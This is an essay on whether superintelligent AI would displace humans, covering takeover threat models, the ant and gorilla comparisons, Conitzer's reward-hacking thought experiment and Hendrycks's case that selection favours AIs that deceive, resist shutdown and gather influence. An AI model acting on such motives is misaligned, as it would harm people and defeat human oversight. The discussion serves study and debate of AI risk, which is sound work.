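# Whether Superintelligent AI Would Displace Humans or Make Them Irrelevant

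## What displacement, irrelevance and replacement mean

Since the nineteenth century, writers on machines have argued that people could lose their central place in the world without anyone setting out to kill them. This loss is generally called displacement, and it means that humans are no longer the ones whose choices and needs shape what happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a mild case, in which artificial intelligence (AI) has taken over nearly all paid work. The economy booms, and people live on dividends, state payments or a basic income and may be richer than they are today. But AI systems make most of the decisions about what to build and buy, and almost all economic activity goes into vast computing facilities and calculations that no human follows, for purposes that matter to no human. Someone living there could still eat well, raise children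 and keep up a hobby, but no major decision would depend on her.

Kulveit and colleagues count this as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward goals it chose. Some people would welcome the leisure. To debate the question, we need to distinguish several outcomes that people often conflate when they discuss AI risk.

### Five outcomes

*Extinction*, the plainest of these terms, means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction. *Disempowerment* means that humans survive but permanently lose the ability to steer their collective future. People already hand decisions to pilots, surgeons and trading software, but this isn't disempowerment because they can take those decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment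 permanent only when no realistic way of restoring human influence remains.

*Irrelevance* means that humans survive but nothing important depends on their work, consent or opinion. *Confinement* means that they live inside a boundary they cannot cross at will. *Replacement* means that another kind of being, a successor, takes over humanity's role.

Each of these can happen without the others. An engineered virus could kill everyone while people still ran the world, and leave no successor. Disempowerment could happen alone if states built an automated system that enforced today's laws forever and that nobody could amend. People would still do the work and travel where they liked, and no successor would have appeared, but they could never change course. Irrelevance without disempowerment is harder to picture, but it could happen if people handed all their affairs to machines for thirty years,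 with no right to interfere, and the machines then handed everything back. Nothing would depend on anyone's consent during those years, but the loss would be temporary. Confinement can also happen alone, as when a lockdown during an epidemic keeps millions of people at home while they go on electing the government that ordered it.

One form of replacement involves no killing or subjection. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, describes some technologists' hope that people will gradually move their minds into machines and so become nearly immortal. The biological species might then end with everybody's agreement. Joy doubted that the result would still be human, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that anyone who counts such successors as a continuation of humanity has to define continuity.

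### Six routes

Several different processes could lead to these outcomes. They differ in who does the acting and in whether anybody wants the result.

| Route | Who acts | Does anyone intend the result? | What happens to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | AIs with projects of their own | No; any harm is a side effect | AIs leave them alone, or use up land, energy or materials that they need |
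| Outcompetition | AIs, and organisations that AIs run, in pursuit of resources | No; each pursues its own growth | Their share of resources and influence shrinks to little or nothing |
| Loss of economic value | Employers and customers who choose cheaper machine labour | No; each wants lower costs | Wages fall or vanish, and people live on property or state support, or go short |
| Loss of institutional leverage | Governments and firms that no longer need human workers, taxpayers or soldiers | Usually not, though some rulers may welcome it | They may keep their formal rights, but officials have less and less reason to heed them |
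| Confinement | AIs, or the people who control them | They intend the boundary, and perhaps no harm | They live inside it, possibly in comfort, with no say over what lies outside |
| Deliberate handover | People with authority over powerful AIs | Yes | Their treatment depends on the AIs' goals, and they may be unable to reverse the decision |

If AIs were indifferent to humans, the effect on humans could range from mild to severe. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997) reports a mild case, the roboticist Hans Moravec's suggestion that AIs would move into space and leave the Earth alone for some time. In a severe case, AIs would want the Earth's land for their own uses.

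One route can also lead to another. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario that begins when companies let language models handle their correspondence because the models are cleverer and more patient than staff. Humanoid robots follow. Some jurisdictions grant them legal rights, and in 2030 they join the workforce as legal persons and soon outperform people at almost every paid task. Humans become a minority of consumers and then of voters. Because covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food, region after region gives up agriculture, and most of the remaining humans starve. Critch and Tsimerman class this scenario as unintentional, but that label fits the starvation better than it fits a late episode in which machines kill violent protesters as pests. They deliberately leave out extinction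 through falling births.

In a deliberate handover, somebody chooses to give up control. In *AI #196*, the newsletter writer Zvi reported a dispute in November 2026 over what its participants call "Handoverism". Critics accused Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, of planning to hand power to its AIs. Zvi thought there was no plan at all, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered the accusation at length.

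### Displacement and deliberate attack

In a deliberate attack, an AI sets out to kill or overpower people. The usual argument for expecting one assumes that an AI will have goals that conflict with human interests, that it can plan against people, and that safeguards will be too weak to stop it. The argument that people will lose their economic value assumes instead that machines will do nearly all work more cheaply than people, that the population lives on wages, and that governments will fail to share out the proceeds.

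The arguments differ in what would refute them. Proof that AIs never disobey would rule out an AI attack, but people could still lose their wages. A secure income for every citizen would make up for the lost wages without stopping a hostile AI. The routes in the table also need separate arguments. For example, showing that AIs would outgrow the human economy gives no reason to think that they would fence people in.

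Sienicki and Sienicki express the separation as a formula. Let C stand for a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause, and let E stand for any of three permanent outcomes: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, or loss of human influence. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

The first term covers successful attacks and other disasters, and the second covers futures where humanity permanently loses its influence without a catastrophe. The first term equals P(C) × (1 − Q), where Q is the chance of escaping all three permanent outcomes once a catastrophe has occurred. Sienicki and Sienicki estimate none of these quantities, so the numbers in this example are invented. If P(C) is 10% and Q is 80%, the first term is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. Better security that halved the chance of catastrophe would lower the first term to 1%. The second term would stay the same, or rise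 slightly because more futures would last long enough for humanity to lose its influence slowly.

People who worry about AI argue along separate lines. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, lists seven chains from six speakers in which AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species. Two other chains, both from one speaker, rest on competitive selection. The counts are too small to show how common either belief is.

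### Superintelligence and alignment

Many of these arguments concern superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. A chess program plays better than any person but has no other skills and no projects of its own. A system with all three properties at a superhuman level might work hundreds of times faster than a person, and Aguirre thinks it could supplant companies and nations as well as individuals. Some routes to displacement require much less capable AI. For example, employers would have reason to stop hiring people once machines were about as good and somewhat cheaper.

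Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what its developers or humanity intend. If engineers solved that problem completely, every AI would do just what its user wanted. Two haulage firms might then each tell an AI to cut costs. If one owner let the AI choose routes, suppliers and staff by itself, while the other insisted on reviewing each decision, the second firm would be slower and lose its customers. If this happened across an economy, people would lose both their wages and their habit of checking decisions, even though every AI had done what it was told. Kulveit and colleagues expect this kind of pressure, and they doubt that people could closely oversee AI labour at the speed and scale it would reach. They therefore apply the word alignment to economies and states as well as to single AI systems.

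An obvious objection is that people would notice and, with obedient and very clever advisers, be well placed to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes this objection to gradual scenarios, criticising them for assuming that nobody challenges AI systems as they advance. Kulveit and colleagues answer that firms profiting from automation would spend part of their wealth on shaping policy and public opinion, so people's power to object would weaken along with their power to earn. How fast it would weaken is a political question that making AIs better behaved would not settle.

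### From Butler to Joy

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, set out an early version of these ideas in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch in June 1863. Half in jest, he extended the theory of evolution that Charles Darwin had published four years earlier to levers, clocks and steam engines. He argued that people were building their own successor as master of the earth. He predicted that humans would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live better than before.

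Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. But he recognized that machines might one day reproduce without help, which would remove their reason for kindness. The same worry recurs in much of the modern literature. He advised destroying every machine immediately, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

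Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), looked forward to intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Hugo de Garis, in *What If AI Succeeds?* (1989), predicted that world politics in the next century would centre on which species was to be dominant, and called for a world conference on the issue. His later paper, *The Artilect War*, describes three groups. Cosmists want to build "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects, and regard humanity as a stepping stone to a higher form of being. Terrans oppose them because artilects might come to see people as pests and wipe them out. The best outcome Terrans can hope for is that the machines leave the planet and ignore everyone on it. Cyborgs want to become artilects themselves. De Garis forecasts billions of deaths in a war among humans over whether to build the machines.

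De Garis argues from processing speed that artilects would have godlike ability. He estimates that the brain has 10^11 neurons, with 10^4 connections per neuron and about 10 signals a second on each connection, which makes 10^16 bit operations a second. By his estimate, a hand-held artilect would manage 10^40, or 10^24 times as many. The comparison proves less than he claims, since he says himself that the supercomputers of his day were close to the brain's rate but far from intelligent. When he asked lecture audiences whether to build artilects, they split roughly evenly. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026), he remains torn on the question himself.

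Joy published his essay in *Wired* in April 2000. It centres on a passage he read in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil before learning that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. The passage describes two scenarios. In one, society relies on machine decisions until people can no longer understand them, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. In the other, a small elite keeps control and has no further use for everybody else. The elite might exterminate the rest, lower the birth rate until they die out, or look after them like domestic animals. Joy condemned Kaczynski but saw some merit in his reasoning. He also quoted Moravec's later book *Robot*, in which competing robot industries bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people cannot afford to live, although Moravec thought that taxes on the robots' output might support humans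 for a long while.

Brown and Duguid, replying to Joy, recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. That record is a good reason to distrust predictions of when the machines will arrive, but it has less bearing on what would happen to people if they did.

In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. They do worse where the work calls for judgment. Newsroom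 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest.

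## The comparison with how humans treat animals

No AI yet outperforms people at nearly everything, so nobody can observe how such a system would treat people. The closest precedent is how humans treat other animals. Ben Goertzel, who founded the AI platform SingularityNET and popularised the term artificial general intelligence, drew the comparison in an interview for TechRadar's *Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad*. He saw no reason why a superintelligent AI would hate, enslave or try to slaughter people. But he said that when he builds a house, he mows down anthills and puts squirrels out of their home, and he could imagine an AI being just as indifferent to people.

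He did not think this was overwhelmingly likely. Developers are building AIs to help people and, mostly, to like them, and he could not see why a system would suddenly stop doing either once it became twice as smart as its makers.

However, Goertzel expects AI to become much more than twice as smart as humans. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 debate on Liron Shapira's podcast about AI risk, he predicted that an AI with human-level ability would become significantly superhuman within about a year and far more so a year or two later. His reassurance and his comparison with ants therefore concern systems of very different power.

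In the same debate he said that a superintelligence might well converge on compassion even if it started out "kind of nasty", but he had tried and failed to convince himself that it would. He does claim to have a mathematical argument that a well-designed AI which is already compassionate would probably stay compassionate as it rewrote its own code. When Shapira asked for his probability of doom, he answered "π percent", because he thinks nobody has a rational way to estimate it. A year earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)* (2025), he had said that people should not expect guarantees about an AI's values.

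### Bacteria, owls and gorillas

Sam Altman made a similar comparison in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post that The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* dates to February 2015, before he started OpenAI. He thought a superhuman machine was more likely to be largely indifferent to people than evil. It might still wipe them out, because most goals could make use of resources that humans now use. He wrote that people who wash their hands don't wish the bacteria any ill, but just don't want them getting in the way of their plans.

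A builder destroys an anthill because it stands on the plot, and would be just as happy if the ants lived elsewhere, but someone who washes her hands kills bacteria on purpose because they could make her ill. An AI that treated humans the way the builder treats ants would harm only the people in its path. If it treated them the way the hand-washer treats bacteria, it would seek out anyone who might interfere with it. Altman adds that having no humans at all could serve a goal such as self-preservation. An AI that attacked humans for that reason would be doing so deliberately, even if it did not hate them.

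The Independent's *What is superintelligence?* summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's fable about a flock of sparrows that decides to steal an owl's egg and raise the chick as a servant. Some warn that they should first work out how to tame an owl, but the flock puts all its effort into finding an egg. Bostrom left the story unfinished because he thinks humanity is still looking for the egg. The fable illustrates indifference poorly, because owls eat small birds. But unlike ants facing a builder, the sparrows choose to bring the owl into their lives and could learn to tame it first.

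The computer scientist Stuart Russell prefers a comparison with gorillas to one with ants. Humans and gorillas share ancestors, but humans became more intelligent and now decide whether gorillas keep their forests. Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether people could keep control over machines more intelligent than themselves. His comparison requires a much smaller difference in ability than the one with ants. Altman makes a related point about chimpanzees, whose brains look much like human brains but produce very different capabilities. At the other extreme, de Garis expects godlike artilects that would surpass humans by even more than humans surpass ants.

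### The argument step by step

These comparisons usually come as images, but they rest on an argument with four premises:

1. A superintelligent AI would exceed humans by about as much as humans exceed other animals.
2. Its projects would use land, energy or materials that people live on.
3. It would care about people no more than people care about animals.
4. People could neither stop it nor offer it enough to make sparing them worthwhile.

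It follows that the AI would harm people incidentally, as builders harm ants.

Writers who use the comparison seldom state a premise their conclusion depends on, that a large gap in ability would leave people with no means of resisting and little to trade. The gap does no harm by itself. An AI far cleverer than people would not hurt them through neglect if it worked only on asteroids, or if it wanted their farmland but cared enough about farmers to leave the land alone.

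### What humans did to animals

How humans treat animals depends mostly on what they want from them. People and their livestock now make up more than nine-tenths of all mammals by weight, and wild species make up the rest. Hunters deliberately killed many of the large wild mammals. Farmers and builders did much of the remaining damage by clearing habitats, though few of them wished the animals any harm.

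Farmed animals are far more numerous than their wild ancestors were, because people want meat, milk and eggs. Many live in cramped sheds and die young. Pets get food, shelter and medical care because their owners enjoy their company, though the owner decides where the animal lives and whether it breeds. Rats, pigeons and foxes live in cities on what people throw away, though nobody planned for them. Residents mostly ignore them, and poison or trap them when they become a nuisance.

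An indifferent AI would have no reason to keep people as livestock or pets, or to set aside reserves for them. Farmers and pet owners want something from their animals, and nature reserves exist because somebody cares about the animals in them. Under the argument above, people should expect to live like wild or urban animals. A family that could get by on the leftovers of an AI economy would be in the pigeon's position, and a family whose village stood on the site of a planned power station would be in the squirrel's.

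Ants are a poor example of a species threatened by human carelessness. Builders destroy anthills all the time, but ants are still among the most abundant animals on Earth because they are tiny, breed quickly, and can live in gardens and roadside verges that nobody wants for anything else. Humans are large, take nearly two decades to grow up, and depend on farmland, fresh water and a mild climate. In these respects they are much more like gorillas, so an AI only as careless as a house builder could harm humans far more than builders have harmed ants.

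### How wide the gap would be

Goertzel thinks it is absurd to suppose that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. Physics allows a given amount of matter to store and process many orders of magnitude more information than a brain does, and evolution does not select for the best possible design. A cheetah runs very fast, he says, but nobody would argue that it is the fastest runner the laws of physics permit.

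This is a good argument that intelligence can exceed ours, but it doesn't settle how far AIs will soon exceed it, or how much practical ability extra information processing would add. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer considers a much smaller gap in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI. Perhaps an AI will understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one subject after a lifetime of study. People could then follow its reasoning with effort and help, and could usefully weigh in on its decisions, which ants can't do with us.

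Conitzer doubts that the gap will stay so small. Humans appeared only recently, so it would be surprising if they had already come close to a peak. They may also be near the limits of what they can grasp, because people still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum theory a century after physicists developed it.

He finds it more realistic that an AI would be vastly superior in some respects, such as speed, scale or engineering, and inferior in others. Such an AI might release an organism that killed everyone even if it could not produce a new scientific theory or keep itself running for more than a year. The comparison with humans and ants would not fit, and the first premise would be false, but people would still be in great danger.

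### Land, energy and materials

In his debate with Goertzel, Shapira compared the world to a game board to argue that AIs and humans could come into conflict over resources. He said that AIs will get steadily better at achieving their goals, and that because they will share the board with people, one player getting what it wants may mean another has to go without. Goertzel called this a childish way to look at the universe. He agreed that AIs would become far better at achieving goals, but he thinks accumulating resources is a human concern that a superintelligence would not share. He said that he could beat his five-year-old daughter and all her friends at their playground games, but that this hardly sums up what he has achieved.

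A superintelligence may have no interest in competing with humans, just as an adult has no interest in winning at tag, but the adult might still want the playground for a car park. Whatever a superintelligence cared about, it would need hardware and energy, and how much would depend on its goal. An AI that wanted only to master Go might never trouble anyone, while one that wanted to grind the Earth into a perfect sphere for an experiment would end civilisation as a side effect.

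Goertzel's own remarks on resources give reasons for both worry and reassurance. When TechRadar's interviewer wondered whether the Earth could supply all that AI would need, he answered that the planet holds a lot that people don't know how to mine but an AGI would. Those mines might well be where people live. When the interviewer raised the water that AI uses for cooling, he suggested putting the AIs on satellites, with solar power and materials from the moon and asteroids. People would have much less to fear from that arrangement, provided the AIs found that moving took fewer resources than staying.

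If AIs left people alone at first, that would not show that they would continue to do so. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI facilities covered 1% of the world's land and doubled in area every five years. They would cover 16% after twenty years and 64% after thirty, and would run out of land in the thirty-fourth year. If the AIs took the cheapest sites first, they would fill deserts before farmland, and most people might notice nothing wrong for two decades. The problem would not arise if the growth stopped or moved off the planet.

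### Bargains and truces

A more hopeful argument from biology is that powerful creatures with conflicting interests mostly cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other, and one side rarely exterminates the other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the monkeys in turn help the wolves find rodents. People could wipe out bees but have good reason to protect them, since bees pollinate crops. Swimmers generally avoid jellyfish, and hardly anyone thinks about plankton. Greater power need not change this pattern, because an AI that could easily exterminate people could also easily avoid them, or find new ways to work with them.

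This argument relies heavily on counting species, and most species, such as plankton, have little that humans want. Counting living species also leaves out those that people have already exterminated. A fairer sample would be large land animals in places that people wanted to farm or settle, and those have fared badly. More power makes both avoidance and extermination easier, but not necessarily by the same amount. If an AI wanted a particular river valley, it could avoid the people living there only by giving up the valley, however intelligent it was.

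Cooperation depends on having something to offer. Bees are fairly safe as long as pollination is hard to replace, whereas people stopped relying on working horses once engines could do the job. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023) that comparing humans to ants is misleading because people and AIs can already talk to each other. Ants could do useful jobs for people, such as working in spaces too small and dangerous for a person, but nobody can explain the job to them or agree on a price.

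Because people can talk, they could bargain with an AI, but only if they had something it wanted and could not get more cheaply elsewhere. For example, an AI collecting a rare orchid might pay people to search for it until it had built enough robots to do so.

Weak parties can also protect themselves by being able to hurt an attacker. Small groups have often inflicted serious harm on much stronger enemies, which gave those enemies a reason to leave them alone. That deterrent would weaken as the AI's advantage grew. Until then, it would also put people at risk, because the more they could harm an AI's plans, the more they would resemble the bacteria in Altman's example.

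Humans would lose a great deal even in some of the peaceful outcomes. A pet cat gets regular meals instead of hunting, and may be better off. People who depended on AI in a similar way would be fully disempowered, even if they never went hungry.

### Whether an AI would care about people

Goertzel's main reason for optimism is that people design AIs, whereas ants had no part in designing people. Pessimists often reply with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, so a brilliant system could care about nothing that humans value. Goertzel calls the thesis dishonest and misleading, though he thinks it may be true in principle.

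Shapira separated three claims that people tend to confuse: that brilliant minds with terrible values are possible, that they are common among possible minds, and that humans will build one. Goertzel thought the first was probably true, was less sure of the second, and said that only the third matters. He said that a random child might not love him, but his own children are not random, because he raised them in a specific way.

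Shapira objected that it is hard to tell how much of a child's compassion is innate. Goertzel granted that children are born with the capacity for it and that engineers would have to supply an equivalent. They would need to design a system with motives at its core and compassion among its top goals, then work alongside it on worthwhile projects as it matured. He considers this no harder than other major feats of engineering. But he also said the mainstream AI industry is not doing it. This weakens the reassurance he gave TechRadar, which rested on the claim that developers already build AIs to help and like people.

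The ant comparison best fits an AI that nobody has tried to make either kind or cruel. Shapira also asked about this case, in which a laboratory wants only to raise its systems' test scores until they become superintelligent. Goertzel said that such a project would not make him very happy, and that he had no strong estimate of what would follow. If the resulting AI were indifferent to humans, it would be because its makers had not cared whether it was kind, though they could have chosen otherwise.

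AIs also differ from house builders because they have learned from an enormous body of human writing. Goertzel told the Future of Life Institute that language models can already understand human values in the sense that they can state them. But an AI could understand what people need without caring about them, just as a pig farmer may know better than anyone what pigs like and still send them to slaughter. In the same interview, Goertzel pointed out that humans invented birth control even though evolution gave them a drive to reproduce, so he does not expect an AI to hold rigidly to the goals its programmers first gave it. He would prefer that it have a standing goal of changing its values slowly and in close contact with people, whose values also change.

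Even people who care about others may do little for them at a distance. Goertzel said that he empathises with other people more easily than with apes or rats, and that a humanlike body might give an AI a head start in understanding us. He also admitted that he gives a decent amount of money to poor people he meets when visiting sub-Saharan Africa, but sends less when he is back home near Seattle and may buy a musical keyboard instead. He was illustrating how inconsistent human values are, but the example also shows that a person can care about others and still neglect them. An AI could likewise wish people well and still build on their land.

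Experiments offer little guidance so far. Goertzel's team has built OmegaClaw, a software agent that can rewrite its own code mid-conversation. It tries to do what its user wants but sometimes misreads the request, and it has occasionally disabled itself with its own changes. The team now has it test changes on a copy of itself first. Goertzel says these agents are not smart enough to be dangerous, and when he described them, his team had not yet added the compassionate goals he favours. The agents' failures come from misunderstanding, so they are weak evidence about whether a far more capable system would care about humans.

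Goertzel's mathematical argument also has a gap for systems at roughly human level. A superintelligence could simulate a change to its own code before making it, to check that the change would leave its compassion intact. A system at roughly human level could not do this reliably, and Goertzel has not found a proof that covers it. He worries most about the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, when national leaders might each control a system and push it to improve faster than their rivals'.

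### Humans in the service of ants

Conitzer asks what it would be like if developers succeeded in making a superintelligence do what people wanted, and the gap between it and people really resembled the one between humans and ants. He puts humans in the AI's position and imagines that ants had somehow aligned them with ants' wishes, as ants would understand those wishes. He then writes a series of short memoirs by these humans. He sets aside whether such control is feasible and assumes that neither ants nor people have enhanced their brains.

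In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. The humans never develop science, so they don't know what to do when a disease kills the ants. In the next, the humans have more freedom, and killing an anteater gives them deep satisfaction. To have more anteaters to kill, they cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies, where some eat many ants before the humans kill them. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain it to them afterwards. AI researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, which means that a system collects its reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

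Tighter rules prevent the farms but leave the ants exposed to disease again. Humans who may only give information can tell the ants where food is, but cannot explain infection to them. If humans may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead a sick ant away from the colony but cannot give it an antifungal treatment. Many colonies collapse in both cases, although the humans know what is killing them.

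The results are stranger in the memoirs with looser rules. In one, the humans may do anything except alter the anthill, which is sacred. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to keep the ants safe, while the ants stay on Earth and don't know what a planet is. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, since an ant that could understand spaceflight would no longer be much like an ant.

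He concludes that none of these arrangements is fully satisfactory, though some people might settle for one of them. The thought experiment bears on the premise about concern because its humans are devoted to ants and still fail them. But people have an advantage over ants that the memoirs cannot capture. They know there are things they don't understand, and they can ask for a cure without knowing how it works, as patients do. They could also tell an AI to consult them before doing anything drastic. This would help as long as they could recognise a bad proposal, which becomes harder as the gap between them and the AI widens.

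Conitzer thinks that much depends on whether moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong, is true. If it is, a superintelligence would probably be better than people at discovering those facts, and people might feel more comfortable letting it make decisions. But they might not like what it discovered. In a footnote, he asks whether they would accept it if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity die out gradually and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

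## Outcompetition by natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety treats AIs as a population and expects the ones that spread most widely to have little regard for humans. In his view, building some safe AIs that care about people would not be enough, because other developers would build less scrupulous ones that crowded them out.

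### Why selection might favour selfish AIs

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. He uses "selfish" as biologists do, for behaviour that helps something spread its own information, often at the expense of others, and that requires no malice. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother will then mate again sooner. A gene that made lions kind to every cub would soon become rare. By this definition, an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless has often behaved selfishly, whether or not it wants anything.

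Selection occurs in any population whose members differ (*variation*), whose later versions resemble earlier ones (*retention*), and in which some variants spread faster than others (*differential fitness*). Hendrycks takes these conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. None of them requires genes, and Hendrycks argues that AIs will meet all three. Companies, armies and private users want AIs for different jobs, so they will give AIs different goals and rules. Engineers reuse code, training data and designs that worked, and they imitate their competitors. Customers keep some products and drop others.

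The Price equation describes how quickly selection changes a population. In its simplest form, where copies inherit a trait perfectly, it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies an agent leaves, and a bar marks an average over the population. Δz̄ is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next, and the covariance Cov(w, z) measures how strongly the trait is associated with leaving more copies. Suppose half the AI agents on the market never break the law (z = 0) and half break it when they expect to get away with it (z = 1). If each lawful agent leaves 1 copy and each lax agent leaves 1.2, then w̄ is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.05. The lax share rises by 0.05/1.1, from 50% to about 54.5%, in one generation. Starting from 1% of the market, lax agents would need about 25 generations to reach half. These figures are invented, but they illustrate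 why Hendrycks cares about the length of a generation. A human generation takes decades, and he thinks several AI generations could eventually fit into a few minutes.

He expects AIs that are lax about rules to have an advantage because they have more options. An AI whose only rule is not to get caught may seldom break the law, but it will do better than a strictly lawful one whenever a profitable crime would go unnoticed. He also expects selection to favour AIs that merely seem useful, are hard to switch off, or gather money and influence. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument in one section. It also counts an AI as selfish if it helps to build a company or infrastructure so complicated that only AIs can run it.

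Animals sometimes help others to their own disadvantage. Biologists explain much of this by kinship, because relatives share genes, or by reciprocity, because the helper may be helped in return. Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would protect people from AIs that surpassed them at everything, because humans would not be an AI's kin and might have little to offer in return.

He proposes three kinds of counter-measures. Developers could design AIs' motives carefully, although he warns that no choice of objectives will prevent every form of deception. They could also build in constraints and inspect what happens inside a system. Institutions could make cooperation advantageous, through regulation or through what he calls an AI Leviathan, a group of cooperating AIs that would restrain selfish ones. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign.

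### A falling share of a growing economy

Even if selection worked as Hendrycks describes, AIs could outgrow humans without taking anything from them. For example, AI-run firms might produce 1 of an economy's 100 units of output and grow by 30% a year, while human-run firms produce the other 99 and grow by 3% a year.

| Year | Human-run output | AI-run output | AI-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
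| 10 | 133 | 14 | 9% |
| 20 | 179 | 190 | 52% |
| 30 | 240 | 2,620 | 92% |
| 40 | 323 | 36,119 | 99% |

If AI-run firms start with 1% of total output and grow 30% a year while human-run firms grow 3%, the ratio of AI-run to human-run output grows by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. The ratio starts at 1/99, so the two sectors produce equal amounts after ln 99 / ln 1.26 years, or just under 20. About 20 years later, AI-run firms produce 99% of total output.

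Over those forty years, human-run output grows every year and more than triples, but the human sector loses almost all of its share of the economy. Someone who worked in a human-run firm and never looked at the national accounts might think things were going well.

Share still matters when people compete for something in fixed supply, such as political influence or land. A lobbyist with 1% of the money in a debate will struggle to be heard. For land, suppose both sectors spend a tenth of their output on renting the same 100 plots and get plots in proportion to what they spend. Human-run firms would hold 99 plots at the start, about 48 after twenty years and fewer than one after forty. By then they could not grow three times as much food, and the steady 3% growth in the table would have ended long before. The robot industries that Moravec imagined would price people out in the same way.

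The argument that AIs' faster growth would leave people with less also needs the premise that this growth would use up something people need and cannot readily replace.

### Competitive exclusion

Ecologists have studied that premise in other species for about a century. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew single-celled organisms called *Paramecium* in tubes with a fixed ration of food. Two species each did well alone, but when he put them together, one died out. A third species, which fed mostly near the bottom of the tube, could live alongside one of the others.

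His name became attached to the competitive exclusion principle, under which only the strongest competitor for a resource survives. *Competitive exclusion and coexistence in a model with age-structured resource* (2026) points out that competitors often coexist in real ecosystems, and that biologists often explain this by niche partitioning, in which they use the resource in different ways.

The standard mathematical treatment uses a pair of equations by Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. With H for the number of humans and A for the number of AIs, they read

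dH/dt = r₁H × [1 − (H + aA)/K₁]

dA/dt = r₂A × [1 − (A + bH)/K₂].

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. K₁ is the carrying capacity for humans, the number the world could support without AIs, and r₁ is how fast humans would multiply with unlimited room. K₂ and r₂ are the same quantities for AIs. The coefficient a measures how much of the humans' room one AI uses, compared with one additional human, and b measures how much of the AIs' room one human uses.

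Suppose AIs have filled the world, so that A equals K₂, and only a few humans remain. The bracket in the humans' equation is then close to 1 − aK₂/K₁, so their numbers recover only if aK₂ is less than K₁. Similarly, a few AIs can establish themselves in a world full of humans only if bK₁ is less than K₂. If both conditions hold, meaning that each population limits its own growth more than it limits the other's, the two coexist. *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (2022) calls this requirement the mutual-invasion criterion, since each population must be able to invade the other's territory from small numbers.

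If only one condition holds, the population that satisfies it drives out the other. *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021) explains that if neither condition holds, the population that starts with larger numbers wins. In that case, humans would have the advantage at first, but could lose it by letting AIs multiply for other reasons.

AIs could displace humans by sheer numbers even if each AI used far less of the resources people live on than a person does. Suppose the world could support 10 billion humans or 100 billion AIs, and that humans don't reduce the number of AIs it can support, so b is zero. If each AI uses 1% as much of those resources as a person does, the human population settles at 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 9 billion. At 5% it settles at 5 billion, and at 10% it falls to zero.

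The growth rates r₁ and r₂ affect how soon the outcome arrives, but they do not appear in either condition. Similarly, in the example of the two kinds of firm, 30% growth determines when AI-run firms dominate, but whether people end up poorer depends on how much the two sectors use the same resources.

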